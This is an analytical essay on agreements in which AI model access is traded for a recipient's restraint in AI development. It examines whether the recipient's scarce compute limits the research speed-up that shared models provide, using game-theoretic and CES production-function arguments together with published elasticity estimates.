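# Limited compute as a safeguard when access to AI models is traded for restraint

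## Trading model access for restraint, and why the recipient's compute matters

In an access-for-restraint agreement, one party (the provider) lets another (the recipient) use its advanced AI models, and the recipient limits its own AI development in return. Either may be a state or a company. The idea borrows from nuclear arms control. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty's parties promised to share civilian nuclear technology.

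AI fits that pattern badly in one respect. An advanced AI model can write code, plan experiments and analyse results, which is the work that produces the next AI model, whereas a power reactor does not design bombs. A provider that shares such a model is lending out research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis that go into AI research, whether people or machines do it. The recipient could use that labour to develop the systems it has promised not to build.

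One reply to this worry is that ideas about AI need testing, which takes many specialised chips. On this argument, a recipient with few chips would still make slow progress, however much research labour the models supplied.

### What the parties exchange

A provider can offer several levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, the recipient's staff send requests through an interface and read the answers, while the model runs on the provider's chips. With hosted agents, the provider runs models that work on the recipient's tasks for hours or days, writing and executing code. At the highest level, the provider hands over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the recipient runs its own copy. The provider can log, filter, slow down or cut off anything that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall weights once it has handed them over. Even with only interface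 access, the recipient can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

Under hosted access, the model runs on the provider's chips, so the recipient can use all of its own for other work. A recipient that holds the weights has to split its chips between running the model and testing the ideas it produces. Hosted access, though more cautious in most ways, therefore removes one of the demands on the recipient's scarce compute.

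Restraint is harder to define. It could mean a ceiling on the size of training runs, a ban on certain lines of research, or domestic rules that stop dangerous models from spreading. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a policy essay on what the United States might trade for such commitments, adds a promise not to steal the provider's model weights. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that a deal could leave the recipient free to work in neighbouring fields, much as the NPT lets its members do civilian nuclear research. The role of scarce chips depends on the terms. If the agreement bans the research, scarce chips limit what the recipient can achieve by cheating. If it only caps training runs, the recipient may lawfully use the borrowed model to keep improving its methods, and scarce chips are then the main limit on its progress.

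### What compute does, and how to count it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, and developers use it in three ways. Final training is the single large run that produces a finished model. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test an idea, for example by training two modest models that differ in one design choice and comparing the results. Inference is running finished models for users. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of inference, unlike the cost of training, grows with the number of users. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and add that staying at the frontier takes continuous research on top of any one model.

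The chip argument depends most on how much compute is available for experiments, but experiments don't need a separate kind of chip. Much of the hardware that serves users can also be used to test ideas. If a recipient gives up a giant training run under the agreement, that would, if anything, free chips for experiments.

Analysts count compute either as a stock of chips or as the operations those chips perform. Because chips differ so much, they usually convert a stock into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs roughly a million billion operations per second at the precision common in training. A thousand H100s running for a month at a realistic 40% of their rated speed perform about 10^24 operations. The conversion works less well for inference, where memory and the links between chips matter as much as raw arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates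 in its regularly updated *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that measured compute only in operations per second would have understated the growth in capacity to run agents.

The amount of AI capability a developer can get from a chip also changes from year to year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. If efficiency doubles, 100,000 chips can do what used to take 200,000, and an inspector counting chips would not detect the change.

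### When sharing keeps a rival out of the race

Stafford and Trager, in a preliminary draft, use a repeated game between two states to study why a leader would share anything with a rival and why the rival would keep its word. Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts G units ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research yields a new unit of knowledge with probability ν. With probability ϕ it also causes an accident or some other harm, which reduces both states' payoffs by λ. A unit that only the leader holds gives the leader a benefit of α per period; once both states hold it, each gets α/2. Each discovery at the frontier has probability θ of being the last step to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the contest. From then on, the winner gains τ per period and the loser incurs a loss of κ.

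Without a deal, the two states race until one of them wins or falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the cooperative alternative, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader discovers something, it shares one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays at G. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends permanently and the race begins. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 per period for every unit it passes on, but in exchange the leader is sure to finish first. The laggard gives up its chance of winning and receives a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research itself. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

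Whether both sides prefer a deal to racing depends on the gap between them and on α, the payoff from ordinary AI advances. When α is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. When α is higher, research is worthwhile even for a state with no hope of winning, so the laggard never drops out unless it gets something in return. The leader then needs a reason to offer a deal. The risk of harmful accidents can be reason enough, however wide the gap. Without that risk, the leader's only reason is fear of losing, which fades as the gap widens. The result is a Goldilocks effect, in which a deal holds only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to accept second place.

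In one of the paper's worked cases, with α at 0.9, ν at 0.4, θ at 0.1, a winner's prize of 1 and a loser's penalty of 4, both states cooperate only when the gap is exactly two units. At one unit the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader will not share. Contrary to what most people would guess, high stakes help the deal here. If the loser's penalty is 1 instead of 4, the leader will not share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough.

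Paying the laggard in money is often less stable. The gap keeps growing under a cash deal, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and at some point the leader may have no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this will defect just before that point, the leader will defect just before that, and the deal unravels back to the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to hit back. (The advantage is not universal: for some values of the parameters only the cash deal survives.)

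Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one variant, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the laggard would benefit from cheating, so the leader refuses to share. Where transformative AI is many steps off, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research is not worthwhile and the deal holds without verification. In the other variant, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule instead. This also works for a middle range of parameter values. However, each variant hides information from only one side, and they acknowledge that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice.

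Their historical case is the NPT. The first American and Soviet drafts covered only stopping the spread of weapons. States close to being able to build a bomb objected, and the final text added a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager interpret this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. The treaty's record is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Some studies they cite found that states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, though one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

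In the game, both states have the same fixed chance of a discovery, ν, so the technology that the laggard receives does not speed up its research. That assumption is reasonable for reactor designs but much less so for AI models that do research. If access raises the recipient's ν, a recipient that cheats or later walks away catches up sooner than it would in the game, and a gap that seemed safely in the middle range may fall outside it.

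The other feature is that the laggard keeps any knowledge shared with it, whereas a recipient of access through an interface keeps only what it learns or distils while using the model. Stafford and Trager do not model interfaces and mention them only in a footnote, as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing the underlying knowledge. Revocable access seems closer to their cash payments than to their technology sharing, since the provider can stop it and leave the recipient with little. If access does nothing for the recipient's research, the recipient may have too little leverage over the provider for the promise to be believable, but if it helps a lot, the recipient may catch up.

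### Sharing systems and sharing chips

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a later report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more specific about what a provider could share. It sorts the options into development resources (compute, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money. According to the report, a state could use all of these in bargaining by making access conditional on joining safety agreements.

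The chip argument depends on their distinction between sharing systems and sharing compute. A shared system spares the recipient the cost of developing its own, while shared compute can be used to train new models, adapt old ones or run applications. Providers can scale back or withdraw compute that they rent out through the cloud, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify the work on shared machines to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Such control is harder once chips have been delivered. An access-for-restraint agreement that relies on scarce compute therefore has to share systems and hold back chips.

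Dennis and colleagues also come close to making the chip argument. They observe that AI resources depend on one another, so published training methods do little for a developer who lacks the chips to use them, and the ability to train advanced models stays with those who have both. This is convincing for final training runs but less so for research, because an experiment can be thousands of times smaller than a final run. They also warn that shared technology can narrow the gap and draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have skipped. They recognize a risk to the recipient too, since a state that stops building its own models and then loses its access ends up more dependent than it was before it signed.

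*Sharing the AI Windfall* makes the most concrete proposal of this kind. The United States would give allied states monitored access to private frontier models, and the allies would take steps at home to keep weaponised AI from spreading. Competitors would get narrower access, such as to models useful mainly for defence, in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development. The provider could offer models one to three generations behind its best, filter their answers, monitor use in real time, and limit how fast a model runs or how many copies run at once. The limits on speed and copies deserve more attention than the essay gives them, because they directly restrict how much research work the models can do for the recipient, and would still do so if a chip shortage no longer constrained it.

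The essay separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. It counts unmonitored access to the best models as power-sharing. But the category depends on the recipient as well as on monitoring. Giving a state a hosted coding agent shifts power if the state can use it to speed up its AI research, and is otherwise benefit-sharing. Whether the state can do so depends largely on its compute.

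These works treat trading access for restraint as a proposal, and none describes an agreement that anyone has signed or formally offered. Stafford and Trager wrote in 2022 and Dennis and colleagues in 2025, so their work doesn't cover later offers. Whether a government has made one since is unconfirmed as of December 2026.

### Who has the compute

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute by any measure, but how far behind China is depends on what is counted. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China had 15%. Abecassis and colleagues repeat those shares, give the European Union 5%, and put the totals at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. They date the counts to October 2025, although the Epoch data they cite is from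 May.

Those counts cover only a fraction of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times their sum, and a few months of growth cannot explain the difference. Broader estimates give China less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. A Taiwanese press report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%, which suggests that the American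 lead is still growing. China's share by number of chips is about 18%, but many of them are weaker models.

The range of 5% to 15% for the best-studied potential recipient is wide, partly because owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so measuring by ownership would make two of the world's leading AI developers look like recipients with hardly any chips.

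A state with a small share of the world's compute can still have a large amount of it. Stanford HAI estimates that world compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state with a tenth of today's total has about as much as the whole world had two years ago, when a great deal of AI research got done. A country like China can be short of chips only relative to the provider. Most other states are also short in absolute terms.

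### The safeguard as a claim

The argument for relying on scarce compute is that a recipient short of chips gains little research speed from the provider's models, and that this stays true for the life of the agreement.

The first half concerns how labour speed-up relates to research uplift. The labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The research uplift is how many times faster the recipient's AI research as a whole goes with the shared model than without it. A labour speed-up of ten could mean an uplift of nearly ten if analysis can stand in for experiments, or barely above one if every idea has to be tested on the same few chips. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily research labour can replace compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements and scarce chips hold research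 back. If it is above 1, they are substitutes and the shortage matters much less.

The second half is about whether the safeguard lasts. Agents may learn to get more out of each experiment, more efficient algorithms may let the recipient do more with the chips it already has, and the recipient may obtain more chips, legally or illegally. An agreement on fixed terms, with access conditions that stay as they were at signing, depends on both halves being true for as long as it runs. Indexed terms tighten or loosen by rule as a measured quantity, such as the recipient's stock of chips, changes. They can still work if the safeguard weakens, provided someone can measure the weakening in time.

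## How limited compute caps the research gain from a shared model

A recipient that gets access to a strong model suddenly has far more research labour but the same number of chips. Economists study a similar problem in factories, where output depends on workers and machines, and one can grow much faster than the other. They usually model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. In AI research, the inputs are research labour and experiment compute, and the output is research speed.

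### The formula and its three cases

The function is:

R = [a·L^ρ + b·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is research speed, L is research labour and C is experiment compute. Each is a multiple of its level before access, so all three start at 1. The weights a and b add up to 1 and measure how much each input matters at the start. For example, if b is 0.45, 1% more compute raises research speed by about 0.45%. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and ρ is σ converted to a form that simplifies the algebra. When access begins, L rises to the labour speed-up, C stays at 1, and the new value of R is the research uplift.

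If σ is below 1 (complements), ρ is negative. As L grows, the labour term a·L^ρ therefore shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of b^(1/ρ), because past some point further ideas have to wait for chips.

If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a · C^b, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Research speed then has no ceiling, but the returns to extra labour shrink. With a at 0.55, each doubling of labour multiplies research speed by only 1.46.

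If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips with more thought, for example by designing smaller tests or dropping weak ideas before testing them. With enough labour, research speed grows nearly in proportion to labour.

### A worked example

Suppose the weights are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and the recipient's compute does not change. The table gives the research uplift for several labour speed-ups. (A speed-up of 4 is about what Anthropic reported for its Mythos Preview model, though METR (2026), an evaluation group, notes that the figure needs a great deal of caution.)

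| Labour speed-up | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.68 | 3.55 | 4.79 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 4.47 | 12.6 | 35.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.22 | 6.44 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The disagreement about σ matters little for a speed-up of 4, since the uplift is around 2 in every column, but it matters a great deal for a speed-up of 100. The chip argument therefore applies mostly to very capable models.

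At σ = 0.5, the recipient's research can never exceed 2.22 times its original speed, but that limit still allows a year of research to be done in less than five and a half months. More than half of the possible gain comes from the first fourfold speed-up in the work the model accelerates. A provider that believes σ is low should worry less about each further improvement in its models after that first speed-up, but it has already given the recipient most of the possible gain.

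### When a shortage of chips lowers the gain

So far, compute in the example has been fixed but not scarce. The argument for the safeguard also includes the claim that a recipient with few chips gains less than a well-equipped one would. Whether that is true depends on σ.

A recipient could have as many researchers as the company to which the weights above apply, but only a tenth of the chips. Gaps this large exist. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. At σ = 0.5, the safeguard works in this example as its supporters hope. A tenfold labour speed-up makes the recipient's research only 1.11 times faster, compared with 1.98 times for the company, and no amount of labour could take the recipient past 1.12.

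Under Cobb-Douglas, the model speeds up research by a factor of 3.55 at both companies. The chip shortage slows the recipient's research to about 35% of the other company's speed, but with the model the recipient is still 1.26 times as fast as the well-equipped company was without AI. A tenfold labour speed-up therefore more than makes up for a tenfold shortage of chips. At σ = 2, the recipient gains more than the well-equipped company, with speed-ups of 7.4 and 4.8 times respectively, because the recipient's research then depends mostly on labour.

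When a chip shortage changes how much a shared model speeds up research, the effect depends on the number of chips per researcher, not the total number of chips in the country. A small state with a tenth of a leading company's chips and a tenth of its research staff does research more slowly to begin with, but a shared model would speed up its work by the same proportion as the company's.

### Estimating the elasticity from four AI companies

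Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wants done. When chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company should then buy more chips per employee, and the size of that shift reveals σ:

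ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here C and L are the actual amounts of research compute and staff, w is the wage, and r is the price of compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Raw compute may be the wrong measure, however, because tests may have to grow with the leading models to remain informative about them. In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Chips were getting cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages.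 With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

These results have nearly opposite implications for an access-for-restraint agreement. If the first is right, a chip shortage barely restrains the recipient, but if the second is right, the shared model adds little to its research.

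The data can't show which of the two is right. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that is hard to reconcile with it: most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The assumption does the most harm in the second specification. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The equation's almost perfect fit to the data isn't reassuring, because training compute is in effect on both sides. That leaves only the response of headcount to relative prices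 to identify σ, and headcount hardly responded.

The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. It stays above 1 when they use only DeepMind's data (2.30) or only the years since 2020 (1.49), but drops to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they calculate that price differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, which overstates the similarity, because the estimate has moved from substitutes to mild complements and is statistically indistinguishable from Cobb-Douglas. One plausible reason for such an adjustment is that better algorithms make the same experiment cheaper, so rental prices understate how much cheaper research compute has become.

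Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of the remaining problems. Their data cover few companies and few years, they do not know which specification is right, and they treat all labour as alike, although a shared model might be smarter or faster than a company's existing staff. A survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), calls their split result an "empirical crux" rather than a settled answer. As late as October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) noted that experiment compute might bottleneck progress but left it out of its model.

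### Greenblatt's exponents

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relies on judgement instead. He guesses that the speed of AI research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The worked example uses these weights. He thinks a Cobb-Douglas function is closer to the truth than a CES function with a hard ceiling, but he trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

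He is also unsure of the exponents, and finds both 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, and the reverse, somewhat plausible. A tenfold labour speed-up gives an uplift of 5.0 with the first pair and 2.0 with the second. The second figure is almost exactly what the central weights gave at σ = 0.5, so a provider could be wrong about the elasticity and still get the right uplift, or be right about the elasticity and get the wrong uplift. For models of moderate strength, the exponents deserve as much attention as σ, though most of the argument has been about σ.

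The evidence for such numbers is thin. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* draws on guesses and poll questions to suggest that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower, once they had adapted. That implies a compute exponent of 0.4. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill get a higher exponent from research budgets. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, and in a competitive market each input's share of spending should equal its exponent. With a compute exponent of two-thirds, a tenfold labour speed-up gives an uplift of only 2.15. But the market for AI chips is far from competitive, so spending shares may be a poor guide to the exponent.

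Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which extra research labour does not speed up. A labour speed-up of 4 therefore makes research about 2.15 times faster but AI progress only 1.75 times faster, and doubling the rate of AI progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3. This difference offers little protection under an agreement that caps training runs, because the recipient's progress would then come almost entirely from algorithms. The recipient would start from a slower pace than a company that is also scaling up, but the whole research speed-up would apply to its progress.

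### Why people disagree about bottlenecks

The fullest arguments come from a wider debate about whether AI could improve itself explosively without new hardware. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that limited compute would prevent this because research needs data from experiments as well as thought. They point out that, among the software fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggested that this could be because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Erdil and Barnett also borrow a σ estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing, and observe that programmers have been automating parts of their own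 work for decades without any explosion in research. They admit that the evidence is poor and that they can't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

Tom Davidson replied in a Forethought research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as rough. With equal weights on labour and compute, the manufacturing elasticity implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than it does today, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and has doubts even about 30, because so many researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software involved. A washing machine factory could not make comparable gains. His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83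 and 1.

Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept the low ceiling, and the disagreement then rests on competing intuitions about imaginary researchers. The ceiling may not matter much for a treaty, though. With the weights from the worked example, a tenfold labour speed-up gives an uplift of 3.1 at the bottom of Davidson's range and 3.55 at the top. If he is right, limited compute restrains a recipient only when its models are far more powerful than those that give a tenfold speed-up.

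Some of Davidson's other reasons bear more directly on an agreement. Economists usually estimate σ over short periods, and longer studies find higher values, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that AI researchers might do that in weeks. An agreement would run for years, so the long-run figure is the relevant one. The economic studies also cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could change it by factors of thousands. And they measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. The CES formula also treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input,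 but there may be several routes to better AI, and a recipient needs only one that uses few chips.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to make it intuitive that bottlenecks are weak by comparing a normal company, which has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, with a slow one that has 800 median researchers and one week. The slow company would surely get much less done. If so, a company with 200,000 researchers and fifty years should get much more done than the normal one, unless today's companies happen to sit exactly where extra labour stops helping. The slow company's low output supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it is compatible with a hard ceiling on the gains from extra labour. At σ = 0.5, researchers who worked fifty times slower would cut research speed by a factor of 28, while unlimited labour would raise it by a factor of only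 2.22. It would also not be much of a coincidence for companies to sit near the point where extra labour stops helping, since they buy both labour and compute and have every reason to keep the two in balance.

Supporters of the compute bottleneck can argue that only near-frontier experiments count, and that researchers cannot get more of those by being clever. Davidson replies that if this were true, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, but it has not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over that period.

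Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, responds that "small" experiments have grown as well. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a full training run, but it would have been a major undertaking a few years ago. He distinguishes advances that help at every scale from those that help only in large models. His team tried several of the first kind on a model with 165 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with cutting it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

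If he is right, a recipient with few chips would miss the discoveries that matter most. However, a reader commenting on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objects that the three largest advances the team identified all began at tiny scale. The reader adds that only one of the techniques they tested counted as scale-dependent, and it was meant to make models cheaper to run, not to improve the score the team measured. Josephson notes that his experiments used a single small model and left out the training that comes after the main run.

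Josephson thinks that tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to find promising ideas. The 231,000 H100-equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in China could run more than 400 500-chip experiments at once. The need for compute to run experiments would hold back a small state or a start-up, but not a large state.

Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments that would provide better evidence. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers. The other would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, though they warn that this may itself need a frontier-sized run, which few organisations can afford. A provider that is also a leading AI company could run both experiments before offering anyone access.

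### Limits on using many researchers at once

A recipient might also fail to use all the labour it receives for reasons that have little to do with its chip supply. Greenblatt warns that making every employee work four times faster is much more useful than employing four times as many people. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising the CES term to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.7, an uplift of 3.55 would shrink to 2.4.

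In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a fixed exponent is still too optimistic, because it lets progress become arbitrarily fast if the workforce is large enough. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each sequence. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and use one another's results. A project can therefore absorb only a limited number of researchers at any given time.

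This limit could protect a provider even if labour and compute turned out to be good substitutes. But the limit changes as tools for coordinating agents improve. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams. A provider that offers hosted agents would probably supply such tools along with the model. Trammell says that hardly anyone has measured the limit, so an agreement could not yet rely on it.

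### Whose chips run the model

The worked example assumes hosted access, so the extra labour uses none of the recipient's chips. A recipient that runs its own copy has to take compute away from experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers a company can run as A·K/c, where K is the compute it sets aside for them, A is the quality of its algorithms and c is the compute one researcher needs.

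Suppose a recipient uses half of its experiment compute to run the model and gets a labour speed-up of 4. Under Cobb-Douglas, the loss of compute reduces the uplift from 2.14 to 1.57. At σ = 0.5, it reduces the uplift from 1.70 to 0.96, so research would be slightly slower than without the model. The recipient would then do better to run fewer copies.

If AI did nearly all of the research labour, labour and experiments would both draw on the same stock of chips. Compared with a company that had the same model and ten times the chips, the recipient would have a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the experiments. Before any adjustment for duplicated work, its research would go at a tenth of the speed whatever the value of σ, so this result doesn't depend on how the dispute over bottlenecks is settled.

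Hosted access gives up that protection, because the provider's chips supply labour that the recipient could not have run on its own. The provider can compensate by limiting speed and the number of copies, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes. If those limits hold the labour speed-up to 2, the uplift is 1.38 at σ = 0.5, 1.46 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.51 at σ = 2. Greenblatt's alternative exponents widen the range to between 1.23 and 1.62. The limits therefore work about equally well whatever the value of σ, as long as the provider can tell how much speed-up a given limit allows.

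## How better AI agents change the cap

The analysis so far has treated the shared model only as a source of labour. More labour brings the recipient closer to the cap its chips impose, without raising it. But better agents may also learn more from each experiment, which would raise the cap. A provider that replaces the shared model with a newer one every few months could therefore raise the cap even if the recipient gets no more chips.

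### More labour, or more from each experiment

Let e stand for how much a recipient learns from a given amount of experiment compute, with a value of 1 before access. In the production function, e multiplies C:

R = [a·L^ρ + b·(e·C)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, the ceiling becomes e·b^(1/ρ), so an agent that doubles e also doubles the ceiling. This has the same effect on research speed as doubling the number of chips the recipient has for experiments.

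An agent could raise e by picking the tests most likely to change the next decision, running them on smaller models, stopping hopeless runs early, or finding a bug before a run starts instead of after it has occupied 500 chips for a week. Part of this is ordinary labour. An agent that spends a hundred hours narrowing a list of ideas is substituting thought for compute, which σ already covers. An agent raises e when it chooses better from the same list in the same amount of time. The two are hard to separate in practice, but they have very different effects when chips are scarce.

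The table compares a well-equipped company with a recipient that has a tenth as many chips per researcher, using the same weights as before. Each figure is the number of times faster research becomes.

| Change | Well-equipped company, σ = 0.5 | Recipient with few chips, σ = 0.5 | Either one, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold labour speed-up | 1.98 | 1.11 | 3.55 |
| Twice as much learned per experiment | 1.29 | 1.80 | 1.37 |
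| Both | 3.57 | 2.19 | 4.85 |

At σ = 0.5, a recipient with few chips gains almost nothing from ten times the labour, but its research becomes 80% faster if it learns twice as much from each experiment. Its research is limited by compute, so anything that lets it do more with the same compute helps a great deal. The safeguard is therefore most vulnerable to better experiments when it is most effective against extra labour.

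Epoch AI, in its study of how developers with little compute keep up, notes that a technique helps them compete only if it helps them much more than it helps rivals with more compute. Doubling e on top of a tenfold labour speed-up multiplies the recipient's speed by 1.98 and the well-equipped company's by 1.80, so it hardly narrows the gap. This is a small concern for a provider that cares only about staying ahead, but a larger one for a provider that also cares about when the recipient could build something dangerous. A recipient working twice as fast gets there in about half the time, whatever the provider is doing.

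A shared model might also raise e by giving the recipient some of the provider's research knowledge. If the provider trained the model on its own code and research notes, the model's outputs may reflect which methods worked and which failed, and the recipient could skip tests that the provider has already run. This is speculative, but a provider could guard against it fairly easily by keeping such records out of the training data of any model it shares.

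### Cheaper AI labour and AI that can do new tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two ways the supply of AI labour can grow. Efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do, so it rises when an AI writes the same kind of code better or with less compute. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and it rises when AI becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

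The tasks are complements in this model, so the ones left to people hold up the rest. If H is human labour, X is AI labour measured in human researchers, and AI can do a share α of the tasks, the total amount of research labour is:

[α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The formula applies as long as AI labour isn't spread too thinly over the tasks it can do. Suppose a recipient has AI labour worth ten times its human staff, and AI can do half of the tasks. Its research labour is 4.3 times what its staff could supply alone. Doubling the AI labour raises that only to 4.8, and no amount of AI labour could raise it above 5.9. If AI learns to do three-quarters of the tasks, the original amount of AI labour gives 9.0, and the limit rises to 35.

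Newer models can quickly reduce the human-only share. Tadepalli measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. By METR's measurements, that length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people, which would cut the human-only share by about 92% in a year. The cut would be 63% at the low end of his range for how research work is spread over long and short tasks. Both figures assume that METR's software and research tasks resemble work inside an AI company. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 kinds of task in its own model research. Those ratings would be a better guide, but Anthropic has published only aggregate shares.

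The paper's main question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. It could in 49% of the simulations, and in 80% of them efficiency was the weaker of the two sides. Those results don't apply to a recipient short of chips, because the only compute in the model is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The paper explains how L grows in the production function but doesn't cover C or e.

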